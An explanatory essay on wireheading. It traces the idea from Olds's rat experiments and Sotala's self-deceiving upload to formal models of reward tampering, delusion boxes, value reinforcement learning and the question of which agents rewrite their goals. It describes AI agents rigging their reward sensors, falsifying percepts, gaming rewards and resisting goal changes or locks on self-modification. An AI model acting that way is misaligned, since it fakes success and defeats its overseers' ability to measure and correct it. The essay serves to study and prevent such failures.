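# Wireheading in self-modifying minds: how a system can come to believe it achieves its goals without doing so

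## What wireheading is and where the idea comes from

Wireheading is a change a mind makes to itself, or to the signals it receives, so that its goal seems achieved when it is not. Most of the writing on it concerns artificial intelligence, but one of the plainest examples involves a human mind. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) imagines an upload, a mind that started out human and now runs as software on a computer. The upload feels stress because its friends die, so it edits itself to believe that they are always alive. This removes the stress even though its friends are still dead.

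Sotala's definition fits the example closely. Wireheading happens when a mind "self-modifies to make it seem like it is achieving its goals" although it is not achieving them. A mind self-modifies when it acts to change its own code, beliefs, goal or way of choosing actions. Humans can do this only crudely. A mind with access to its own source code could do far more, though Sotala expects self-modification to be harder for uploads than for purpose-built AI systems, especially if nobody fully understands the human brain by the time uploads exist. There are no uploads yet, but he cites a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that suggests they may become feasible by mid-century.

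Whether the upload is wireheading depends on the goal it had before the change. If it wanted its friends to live, it has failed but believes it has succeeded. If it only ever wanted to stop feeling stressed, it got what it wanted and is not wireheading. It would also not be wireheading if it had turned its stress down but still knew that its friends were dead. Sotala counts edits of roughly that kind, such as removing the neural effects of boredom and fatigue, among the advantages of being digital.

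### The parts of a mind, and where a false success gets in

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act from numerical feedback. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) presents it in a simple model. At each step, the agent acts and its surroundings return a percept, which is one unit of input. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. The agent's belief gives the probability of each possible next percept, given any history and next action. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on the history.

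A utility function assigns a number to each possible course of events according to how well it meets a goal. In this model, each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the value of a whole future is the sum *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …, where γ is a fixed factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. In the special case of reward, the percept has two parts, an observation and a number, and the utility at each step is the last number received. A reward-based agent therefore gets its measure of success through the same channel as everything else it senses.

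The model treats self-modification as an extra component of each action. When the agent moves a knight in chess, for example, it also selects the policy or utility function it will have at the next step, usually the one it already has.

A mind's progress measure is whatever records how well it is meeting its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, it is a register inside a chess-playing robot that holds the number of games the robot has won. This simple robot could appear to succeed without winning in several ways. It could increment the register without playing, which is Omohundro's own example. It could tamper with its percepts, like the chess agent described in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), which can modify its sensors so that they always report maximum reward. It could leave the sensors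 and register alone and give itself false memories of winning, which is more or less what the upload did. Or it could replace its utility function with one that gives full marks to everything. Everitt, Filan and colleagues imagine a bug in a chess program's text interface that lets the agent do this with a single typed command. Changing only the robot's policy would not make anything look achieved, although it would determine what the robot does afterwards.

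Omohundro's robot, however, has a utility function that amounts to "make this register as big as possible", so it achieves its own goal when it makes the register bigger. It fails only relative to what its designers wanted, which was for it to play chess. The same is true of any agent that maximises reward and finds a way to feed itself reward. Researchers address this by including the designers' purpose in the model. Everitt and Hutter separate the reward that a judge gives out from the reward that the agent observes after any tampering. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, distinguish the "implemented" reward, which the agent receives, from an "intended" reward, which it never sees. For agents of this sort, the original goal therefore has to mean the task that the reward stood for. The upload example doesn't need this definition, because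 the upload failed at its own goal.

### From rats to software

The idea goes back to an accident in a psychology laboratory. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024) memoir of James Olds, he put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst, so he repeated the shocks only in that spot. Tests followed in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal can work a lever.

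Olds published the result with Peter Milner, then a graduate student in the same laboratory, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). They reported 1,920 lever responses an hour, or about one every two seconds, according to The Next Web (2021). A Macmillan textbook caption, *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, gives a higher figure based on a 1956 article by Olds, saying that some of his rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

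Retellings tend to include stronger claims. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy writes that the rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and that they lost all interest in sex, sleep, food and water and died early. He takes the grid from a secondary source and gives no specific source for the deaths, so that part deserves some caution.

It is also unclear whether the rats enjoyed the stimulation. The Next Web notes that later neuroscientists have questioned the "pleasure centre" reading and suggested that the current may have produced wanting without liking. If they are right, the stimulation kept driving the rats back to the lever, but they may never have had anything like a sense of success. The experimenters, rather than the rats, also implanted the electrodes. For these reasons, the rats are a rather poor example of a mind that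 misleads itself, though they illustrate a short-circuited feedback system well.

Yampolskiy, like Africa and Ting, traces the word "wireheading" to the rat experiments. The earlier glossary in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) credits two works of science fiction: Larry Niven's story "Death by Ecstasy", in which people run electrodes into their own pleasure centres, and Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller*. The two accounts are compatible if the phenomenon came from the laboratory and the name from Niven.

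Yudkowsky's book proposes a design for an AI that would benefit humans. He defines a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. He also applies the term to any part of a goal system that assigns itself unearned value. This happened with a rule in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program of the early 1980s.

His main target, though, was an argument he called the wirehead fallacy. It holds that every goal-seeking system must end up caring more about the code that registers success than about the goal, so every sufficiently intelligent mind will wirehead. One of his replies is a regress. Suppose a mind confuses success with a counter of successes and starts converting solar systems into storage for an ever larger number. By the same logic, it should then confuse the counter with its belief about the counter and be satisfied with merely *thinking* that the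 number is large, and so on. The regress is a decent reason to doubt that wireheading is inevitable, but it does not rule out minds that stop at the counter, as a robot with Omohundro's register as its goal would.

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected almost all advanced systems to protect both their utility functions and their "utility measurement systems". In his talk on the paper, he said that a robot is vulnerable if its utility function is stated in terms of the register, but that if it is stated in terms of what should happen in the world, "you don't have that problem". Sotala cites both Yudkowsky and Omohundro for the term, yet his example of an upload is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's assurance, because the upload cared about things in the world and still fooled itself. This may be because human minds do not work like utility maximisers, but any mind has to judge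 the state of the world through its beliefs, which can be wrong.

### Rival definitions

Later writers disagree on what the word covers. For Sotala (2012), self-modification is part of the definition. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, write of an agent that may "wirehead" its own reward function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues, by contrast, define wireheading as subverting the evidence or reward that comes from the environment, and say it "is not a form of self-modification". They therefore call their chess agent's rewriting of its own utility function a hedonistic self-modification, and leave wireheading to Everitt and Hutter's companion paper.

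Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, the general name for an agent's exploiting loopholes in the way its reward works. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement. Their formal test looks at how an action affects what the agent observes. An action focused on the task does so only by changing the state of the world, while a wireheading action does so by some other route, so that the same state of the world yields a better reading. For example, instead of winning a board game, an agent could bend the camera that observes it, which improves the reading without changing the board.

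Africa and Ting also describe reward hacking as a case in which the reward function correctly measures what its designers built it to measure. Tampering with the measurement hardly fits that description, so it is a subset of reward hacking only in the looser sense of the term.

Yampolskiy uses the term most broadly. He counts as wireheading any direct triggering of a reward system without the actions that normally earn the reward, including drug use, counterfeiting money and cheating in exams.

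From here on, "wireheading" means any change to a mind or to its signals that makes its goal seem achieved when it is not. This broad sense covers Sotala's cases as well as those of Everitt and Hutter. Whether the robot bent its camera or rewrote its utility function makes little difference to the original goal, because either way it isn't playing chess. The narrower usage is still useful for discussing remedies. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that a certain kind of agent will not rewrite its utility function for an easier one, but they note that the result does not cover whether the same agent would tamper with its percepts.

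### What wireheading is not

An upload might believe that a dead friend is alive because nobody has told it otherwise. This is an honest error, because the upload did nothing to cause the belief and a phone call would correct it. A wireheaded upload has arranged to believe that its friend is alive whether or not that is true.

Exploiting a badly specified goal is also different from wireheading. Suppose the designers ask for as many wins as possible and the robot plays only beginners. Its wins are real and accurately counted, but the designers asked for the wrong thing. Africa and Ting stress that the remedies differ, since a bad specification needs to be improved, while wireheading calls for a design that prevents the agent from controlling its reward signal. Brian Tomasik makes a similar distinction when he writes that specifying AIs' goals precisely remains extremely hard even if they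 never fool themselves. Some cases are close to the boundary. Africa and Ting's examples of reward hacking include a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The gripper made the image misleading without tampering with the camera.

A mind can also lose its goal by accident. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that an agent that doesn't understand how its actions affect its own workings is indifferent to modifying itself, and may do so with bad results. Their examples of unplanned "self-modification" include a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books after a mutation or a malicious suggestion. It may then burn a great many, which badly harms its original goal without making that goal look achieved. The chess agent that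 sets its utility to the maximum, by contrast, picks its new rule because everything will then count as success.

Sotala offered his two defences against accidents like these, not specifically against wireheading. After describing the upload, he says that even if a mind avoided wireheading, altering its own motives could still leave it worse at pursuing its original goals. To guard against that, he suggests, the mind might try to prove formally that a proposed change leaves its current goals as they are, an idea he credits to Yudkowsky. Or it might make modified copies of itself and test them intensively, an idea he takes from Carl Shulman. It is unclear whether either method would also catch wireheading. The deluded upload in his example still wants its friends to be alive, so a proof that its goal had not changed could be correct despite the delusion.

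## How a mind can falsify its own evidence of success

A mind can fool itself by falsifying its percepts, or the beliefs it builds from them, so that failure looks like success. It can do this without changing its utility function.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models corrupted percepts with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which represents any means an agent has of altering its own input. The paper's agents are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which no real computer could run. Such an agent finds any shortcut that exists, so how it uses the box depends only on what it is trying to maximise.

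Each step runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action in two parts: an ordinary action, such as moving a chess piece, and a program for the box.
2. The ordinary action goes to the "inner environment", which is the world proper, and the inner environment returns an observation.
3. The box runs the agent's program on that observation.
4. The agent receives the program's output as its percept.

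At the start, the program passes every observation through unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that it has a box and must find out by exploring. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box sufficiently likely for their argument to hold. They also assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so it does not react to the deception. They then consider four agents that differ only in their utility function and how much weight they give each future step.

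The reward-seeking agent's utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and it gives equal weight to a fixed number of future steps. It programs the box to replace every reward with 1. Its only reason not to use the box is that the box might not exist. If it expects an average reward of *r̄* from working honestly, it will switch to the box by the time it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − *r̄*). This threshold is about 67 per cent for an agent that expects 0.5 and about 91 per cent for one that expects 0.9. Doing well at the task therefore postpones the switch, but if the honest average is below 1, so is the threshold, and an agent that becomes confident enough that the box exists will cross it.

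The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the step when it achieves its goal, which it can do only once, and 0 at every other step. Each step of delay halves the value of success. The agent judges success purely from its observations, so it programs the box to play the shortest series of observations that would count as success. Suppose this series takes three steps and actually achieving the goal takes ten. Faking success then has a value of 2⁻³ if the box exists, compared with 2⁻¹⁰ for achieving the goal. The agent therefore prefers to fake success if it assigns a probability above 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 per cent, to the box existing.

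The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It programs the box to output something trivial, such as the same symbol forever, and then makes no more mistakes. It would make fewer errors learning that the box exists than learning how a complicated world works, so it starts using the box before it has mastered the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because the box is of little use to it. This agent begins with a large set of possible worlds, each with a probability, and its utility rises as its observations rule them out. Its utility is minus the total probability of the worlds that still fit its history, counted only at a single step a fixed distance in the future. The agent wrote the box's program and already knows what it will output, so the output rules out no more worlds. It also hides the inner environment, where the agent still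 has something to learn. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Ring and Orseau therefore suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best candidate for a general AI in a world with many opportunities for self-deception. That seems too generous. The agent resists the box because it has no task whose completion the box could fake, which also makes it unsuitable for somebody who wants an agent to play chess. Valuing the unexpected is another weakness. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated two closely related agents that value unpredictable input, and found that they could get "hooked on noise", settling on a source of random signals and no longer exploring. In one comparison, these agents explored about 87 and 73 per cent of a small grid in 200 steps, while an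 agent that valued only the information it gained explored nearly 99 per cent. Ring and Orseau's box runs a program that the agent wrote, so its output doesn't surprise the agent, but a box that could produce genuine noise would presumably attract an agent that values surprise itself.

The agents that do use the box differ in how much they must falsify. The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only the reward in each percept, so it can still see the rest of the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must overwrite their observations, so they no longer see the world as it is. Ring and Orseau compare this with human drug use and find these two agents the closer match, because the reward-seeking agent can still reason and take in information. Being unable to see the world is a handicap if something in it can destroy the agent, a possibility their paper goes on to examine.

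*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that an agent that shares its observations with its reward function has some reason to leave them accurate, because it needs them to act. Giving the reward function a separate feed removes that reason.

### A distortion between the judge and the agent

Everitt and Hutter reduce the box to a single function. When the judge gives out a true reward *ř*, the agent receives

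*r* = *d*(*ř*),

where *d* is whatever distortion the agent has brought about in its own sensors. If it has left them alone, *d*(*ř*) = *ř*. The sensors are physical objects, so the model counts *d* as part of the state of the world, and one action can change both the chessboard and the distortion.

In the chess example, the judge gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent has rigged its sensor so that *d* always returns 1. If it loses, the judge sends *ř* = −1, but the agent receives *d*(−1) = 1. If it wins, it receives *d*(1) = 1, so the result of the game no longer affects its reward.

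A chess-playing agent that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins nine games in ten and loses the other, expects a reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per game. If it rigs the sensor, it receives 1 every time. Only an agent certain of winning would gain nothing by rigging the sensor, and an agent that strong at chess may well be good at finding ways to rig sensors too.

Aslanides built this choice into AIXIjs, a set of demonstrations that run in a web browser. A scaled-down relative of AIXI searches a small grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile changes the agent's sensors so that every later percept carries the largest reward the software can handle, roughly 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores normally until the sensor tile is within six steps, then abandons the search and heads straight for it. Afterwards it does nothing useful, because every action brings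 the same reward.

This experiment illustrates the argument but adds little evidence for it, since Aslanides designed the grid so that wireheading would be the best option. The agent must also have had a model of the world that predicted what the tile would do, because it set out for the tile from a distance. An agent with limited foresight looks well behaved until a shortcut comes within its planning horizon, so good behaviour up to that point is little guide to what it will do next. Africa and Ting note that empirical demonstrations of wireheading remain limited, though trained agents have now shown something like it. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents an action that reset their own needs. They learned to solve a key-and-door puzzle in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without that action.

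### Defining the goal on a model of the world

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent ignores its own actions when it judges success. A designer could have the utility function take those actions as input too, including the programs the agent sent to the box. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* confirms that this can work in principle. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that takes the agent's whole history as input and gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. But anybody who could write such a function could usually install the policy directly.

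Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy in 2012. He wanted the agent's utility function to apply to its model of the world instead of its input. Percepts would still matter, because the agent builds the model from them, but a flattering percept would have no value in itself. In Everitt and Hutter's version, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*).

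Here *B*(*s* | *a*) is the agent's probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and the sum runs over all states. The observed reward *r* does not appear in the formula. A chess agent of this kind gives −1 to a lost game even if its sensor will report a win, because it can foresee both the loss and the false report when it chooses its action.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent in a grid that is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area and can see only four nearby tiles. By visiting a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. If its reward depends on the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area, its best plan is to fill its view with fakes and go there. If its reward instead depends on where it believes the diamonds are, the fakes gain it nothing, as long as its beliefs account for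 them. There is good reason for its beliefs to do so, because the view is clear at the start and the agent can clear it again later, so a model that tracks the real diamonds makes better predictions.

This remedy works only if the utility function does not depend on the state of the sensors. Everitt and Hutter construct one that does, valuing each state of the whole modelled world, sensors included, by the reward that the sensors would show there. This function applies to the model, as Hibbard asked, yet an agent that maximizes it has a full incentive to wirehead. If the utility function is slightly sensitive to the sensors, so that tampering changes the utility of any state by at most some small amount ε, the incentive to tamper is correspondingly weak. Hibbard has told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from their formal version, though they think a similar argument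 applies to both.

Designers also have to write a utility function that scores the agent's beliefs. Chess positions are easy to score, but Everitt and Hutter give "make humans happy" as a goal that would be hard to specify, particularly if the agent represents the world in a form its designers cannot read, as a neural network does. If the function interprets the agent's beliefs incorrectly, the agent can seek out beliefs that are wrongly scored as success. A correct function can also become wrong when the agent's model changes. Suppose that the agent first records 90 per cent confidence in a win as (0.9, 0.1), with the probability of winning first, and that after further training it records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that still uses the old order will now reward losing.

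Finally, the agent must sometimes be able to observe whether it is making progress. If it would always observe the same things whether a friend was alive or dead, then training a model to predict observations would not teach the model to represent the difference, and a utility function applied to the model could not take that difference into account.

### Treating reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter propose value reinforcement learning, which is meant to spare the designer from writing the utility function by hand. The agent assumes that the judge has some true utility function, gives each candidate *u* a probability *C*(*u*), and treats the rewards it receives as evidence about which candidate is right. It then tries to maximize the function it has inferred.

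On its own, this changes nothing, because Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as a reward-seeking agent would. A second chess example shows how it goes wrong. The agent can steer the game to a neutral position or to a loss, and it is considering two utility functions. Both give 0 to the neutral position, but the true one gives −1 to a loss and the false one gives +1. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the true function and 1/3 to the false one, so it ought to avoid losing.

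Instead, the agent loses on purpose with its sensor rigged to report a reward of 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so the agent becomes certain that the false utility function is correct. That function gives the loss a value of 1, which is more than the 0 the agent could get from the neutral position. Its goal is still to do whatever the judge values, but it has falsified its evidence about what that is.

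"Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning" proposes restricting which actions the agent may take. The agent forecasts rewards in two ways. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that its sensor will show reward *r* in state *s*, taking any rigging into account. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability based only on the candidate utility functions, as though the sensor were unrigged. An action is "consistency preserving" if *B* and *C* are equal for every possible reward in every state the action might lead to. If the agent loses with its sensor rigged to show a reward of 1, *B* gives that reward a probability of 1 but *C* gives it only 1/3, so the action is forbidden. The agent may still lose with an unrigged sensor, but the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

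The restriction stops the agent from picking an action for the conclusion it will produce. Before a permitted action, the agent's expected later belief in each utility function equals its present belief. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not make anyone more confident that there is milk, although seeing the milk should. Rigging the sensor is like looking inside while holding up a picture of milk. For permitted actions, the value formula simplifies to

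*V*(*a*) = Σ *B*(*s* | *a*) *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*),

summed over states and candidate functions, and the observed reward drops out just as it does from Hibbard's. The designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering or inspect the agent's internals to find out whether its sensors are intact, which is the proposal's main attraction.

Everitt and Hutter appear to make a slip in this example when they also count a loss with a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 as permitted, and value it at −1/3. By their definition it is not permitted, because this sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, whereas the candidate functions predict 1 with probability 1/3. Without this restriction, the formula would value the swapped loss at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = +1/3, and the agent would choose it over the neutral position. The slip does not affect the general theorem.

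Everitt and Hutter also tested the agent in a toy world of 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: accurate, inverted, stuck on the worst reward or stuck on the best. A reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck on the best reward. The restricted agent used two states known to have accurate sensors to assign probabilities to ten candidate utility functions, then chose among the permitted actions. Under most parameter settings, the permitted actions led only to states with accurate sensors. The test shows that the filter can detect tampering in a simple world, but gives little evidence of how the agent would behave if some tampering got through.

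The theorem assumes that the two forecasts agree wherever the sensor is accurate, that at least one permitted action exists, and that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. How to guarantee the first assumption in general remains an open question. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it does not yet apply to an agent that acts over a long period.

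Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that an agent with no incentive to wirehead might still do it by accident, and that somebody else might do it to the agent. The consequences could be serious, because the agent interprets every reward as though it came straight from the judge. If a fault left the sensor stuck on 1 during a losing game, the agent in their example would conclude that it was supposed to lose. Another problem arises if the candidate functions include "the judge values whatever the sensor shows", because no reward will ever count against that candidate. Everitt and Hutter can only suggest that its initial probability may be too low to matter.

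*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* describes a wider version of the problem, in which the agent never observes the true utility function and so cannot learn from experience how its evidence relates to that function. The designer has to specify the relation, and if the designer assumes the source of the evidence is reliable, the agent will misread corrupted evidence. Alternatively, the agent can estimate what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and pursue that function instead. In some circumstances the agent can learn this estimate from experience, but the estimate may take a lot of computation, and the agent may ignore a genuine correction that nobody would have made under the harmless policy.

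### The upload's delusion, worked through

The upload that Sotala describes has no judge, and it changes its beliefs directly. To believe that its friends are always alive, it needs a standing rule that makes it disbelieve every friend's death, past or future. If it only came to believe that one friend, Anna, was alive today, the next death would upset it again. Sotala doesn't specify how this rule would work, but the upload's other beliefs limit the options.

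The upload's memories are the first obstacle to believing that Anna is alive. It remembers the call about her death, the funeral and perhaps taking in her dog. If it deletes only the call, its memories of the funeral and the dog will still conflict with the belief. It also has to forget making the edit, since a memory of installing a false belief is strong evidence that the belief is false. A diary entry or a letter of condolence could also reveal that Anna is dead, so the upload must destroy such records or become unable to take them in.

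The edited belief also affects what the upload concludes from the facts it still knows. Suppose it sets the probability that Anna is alive to 1. No evidence can then lower that probability, because a possibility with zero probability stays at zero however well it explains the facts. But the upload must still explain why Anna has not written for a year. Say it starts with a 2 per cent probability that she has broken off contact and a 98 per cent probability that the friendship is fine. A year of silence has a probability of 90 per cent if she has broken off contact, and 0.1 per cent if the friendship is fine. With death excluded, the upload ends up about 95 per cent sure that Anna wants nothing more to do with it, which may be no less stressful than grief.

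To prevent that, the upload would have to keep altering its percepts. Faked messages from Anna might be enough at first, but eventually she would have to answer questions, remember old jokes and come to dinner, which would require something close to a simulation of her. Mutual friends pose a bigger problem because they know she is dead and will probably say so. The upload must mishear them, avoid them or replace them with simulations too. It then resembles Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which can keep up the appearance of success only by cutting itself off from accurate information about the world.

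A less thorough edit could just keep the upload from asking awkward questions. It would believe that Anna was alive but never wonder why she didn't write, and it would lose interest whenever somebody mentioned her funeral. People can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing, and an upload might inherit that tolerance. The delusion might then need far fewer changes than it would if all the upload's beliefs had to be consistent, but any conversation about Anna could expose the conflict.

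Whether a mind that still cared about its friends would choose this edit depends on which beliefs it uses to judge the outcome. Before the edit, the upload knows that Anna is dead. If it uses that knowledge to predict how its friends will be afterwards, it will see that the edit does nothing for her. If it considers only what it will believe afterwards, the edit looks excellent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* reaches a similar conclusion about artificial agents whose reward depends on their beliefs. An agent that judges the future by its current model has no incentive to corrupt that model, as long as the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

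Everitt and Hutter compare wireheading to the experience machine, Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a device that offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. They say a reward-seeking agent would enter the machine, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would not. A human upload is probably a mixture of the two, since people care about their friends and also about their own distress.

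For Anna alone, that mixture could favour the delusion. Nothing the upload does will bring her back, so its concern for her welfare gives it no reason to prefer either option, and even a small desire for calm is enough to decide the choice. But the rule also protects the upload from future grief by making it believe that its living friends cannot die. That belief removes its reasons to prevent their deaths, for example by calling an ambulance when one of them collapses or nagging another to see a doctor.

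The upload has a better option than deluding itself. If it can rewrite its memories, it can presumably also turn down its stress, which would bring the same relief and leave it able to look after the friends it still has. It would choose to turn down the stress if it compared the two options by their effects on its friends and on its own distress. It might still prefer the delusion if it thought that feeling calm about Anna's death would be disloyal, and that it should feel calm only if she were alive. Its attachment to Anna would then be part of the reason it deceived itself about her.

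## Which minds would choose to rewrite their own goals

A mind can also change its goals while keeping an accurate view of the world. An upload that mourns its friend Anna could delete its attachment to her, and a chess agent could give itself a utility function that every position satisfies. Whether a mind would choose such a change depends mostly on whether it judges the change by its current goal or the one it would have afterwards.

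### Omohundro's case for goal protection

Omohundro points out that a self-modification affects everything a system does from then on. A chess robot that finds a faster algorithm will play better forever, so it has a strong incentive to improve itself. But a change that subtly alters its goal will make it behave badly forever by its present standards. He therefore expects such a robot to study its own workings before it changes them. He also expects it to state its goal explicitly, so that when later versions modify themselves, their changes still serve the present goal.

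When the robot considers replacing its goal, it can only judge the replacement by the goal it already has. A successor with a different goal would win fewer games of chess, so the robot rejects the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, applies the same reasoning to a much milder change. If somebody tried to make the robot play checkers as well, it would resist because it would then play less chess.

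Falsifying the progress measure fails the same test. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro explains why a chess machine whose goal is to win games would not tamper with its counter of wins. The machine models a version of itself that increments the counter, predicts that this version would spend its time counting instead of playing, and rejects the change. This works only if the machine's model represents "games of chess" and "winning" correctly, and Hibbard's proposal has the same difficulty.

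The argument also needs a mind with a consistent goal. Omohundro thinks advanced systems will acquire one because inconsistency wastes time and energy. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. An upload, though, would start with a human's mixture of conflicting wishes, and the argument doesn't establish which of them it would use to judge a change. If it used the wish to stop grieving, deleting the attachment to Anna would look like progress.

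Omohundro doubts that designers can simply forbid self-modification. If they lock the machine code, a system with a reason to change itself will look for a way around the lock. If they give it a revulsion to editing itself, it may build a proxy to run the modified computations, or add a software layer that it can edit without touching its source code. Yampolskiy expects that hiding or hardwiring the reward function will work for early systems but backfire with superintelligent ones. If they are right, safety depends on what the system would choose to change.

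Omohundro allows three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function has to be physically stored somewhere:

- An agent's utility function might refer to itself. If its utility is the total time for which the function stored inside it has the value zero, its best plan is to edit the function. Omohundro doubts that anybody would want to build such an agent.
- An agent might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage, if it believes it will never use them. He thinks this is unlikely too.
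- An agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution, even costly retribution, and reveal it to its opponent as a deterrent. He credits this case to Carl Shulman.

*Rational agents have universal drives* also describes cases where a system changes its goals under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep only some of its goals than be destroyed. In both cases, the system judges the change by its present goals and agrees because refusing would serve them worse.

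### How three kinds of agent value a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues formalized this argument and looked for the conditions under which it fails. Their model lets the agent make any change to itself at any step. No real agent could do that, but they deliberately made this assumption because an agent that declines harmful changes when every change is available will also decline them when it has fewer options. If the agent selects a new utility function, which defines its goal, it then follows the best policy for that function. They still measure its performance by its original utility function.

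Write *h*₁ for the history up to the end of step 1, *h*₂ for the history up to the end of step 2, and so on. Write *u*₁ for the utility function the agent starts with, *u*₂ for the one it selects at step 1, and *u*₃ for the one it selects at step 2. A **hedonistic** agent values a future at

*u*₂(*h*₁) + γ*u*₃(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …,

so it scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. An **ignorant** agent and a **realistic** agent both use

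*u*₁(*h*₁) + γ*u*₁(*h*₂) + γ²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …,

which scores every step with the present utility function. They differ in how they predict the future. The ignorant agent expects its current policy to go on choosing its actions whatever it does to itself. The realistic agent expects its actions to come from whichever policy it has installed.

The chess agent can type a command to fix its utility at 1. Suppose its discount factor γ is 0.9 and honest play is worth 0.6 a step by its original goal. Once its utility is always 1, it has no reason to prefer a good move to a bad one, so suppose its play is then worth only 0.1 a step by that goal. A constant *x* at every step has a total discounted value of *x*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*x*.

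| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (10 × 0.1) = 1.5 | Refuses |

The realistic agent values the rewrite at 1.5. Its old policy still chooses the chess move that accompanies the rewrite, and that move is worth 0.6. From the next step on, the agent earns 0.1 a step, which is worth 1 at that point and 0.9 now. Typing the command would also take the other two agents from 6 to 1.5 by the original goal, but only the realistic agent takes this into account.

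Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, Theorem 14 states that replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1 is an optimal choice. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and an agent that keeps selecting the constant function gets exactly that. An agent that kept its original utility function could match this only by earning utility 1 at every step. The theorem holds even if the hedonistic agent correctly predicts how badly it will play after the change, because it scores those future losses with the new function, which gives them 1 as well.

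Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the self-modification they make at one step. Its utility function and its probabilities for the next percepts don't depend on modifications, and it assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, so it predicts the same future in both cases. The chess agent sees 6 either way and might type the command for no reason. Everitt and colleagues expect designers who assume that actions can affect only the outside world to produce this kind of agent.

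Theorem 16 shows that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it chooses also acts optimally by the original utility function. An optimal initial policy picks the best available first action, which includes a choice of the next policy. Suppose the next policy would do worse than the initial one after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so choosing that policy would be worth less than keeping the initial one, and the action would not have been the best available. The next policy must therefore also act optimally, and the same reasoning applies to each policy after it.

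Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents maximize the quantity that defines performance. Theorem 16 shows that all their later policies are just as good. Bill Hibbard had already proved in 2012 that an agent could have an optimal policy that never modifies itself. Ignorant agents could have such a policy too, but they may also have optimal policies that ruin them. For realistic agents, Theorem 16 rules out harmful changes under every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. It still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that leads to the same moves with less computation.

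### What the theorem takes for granted

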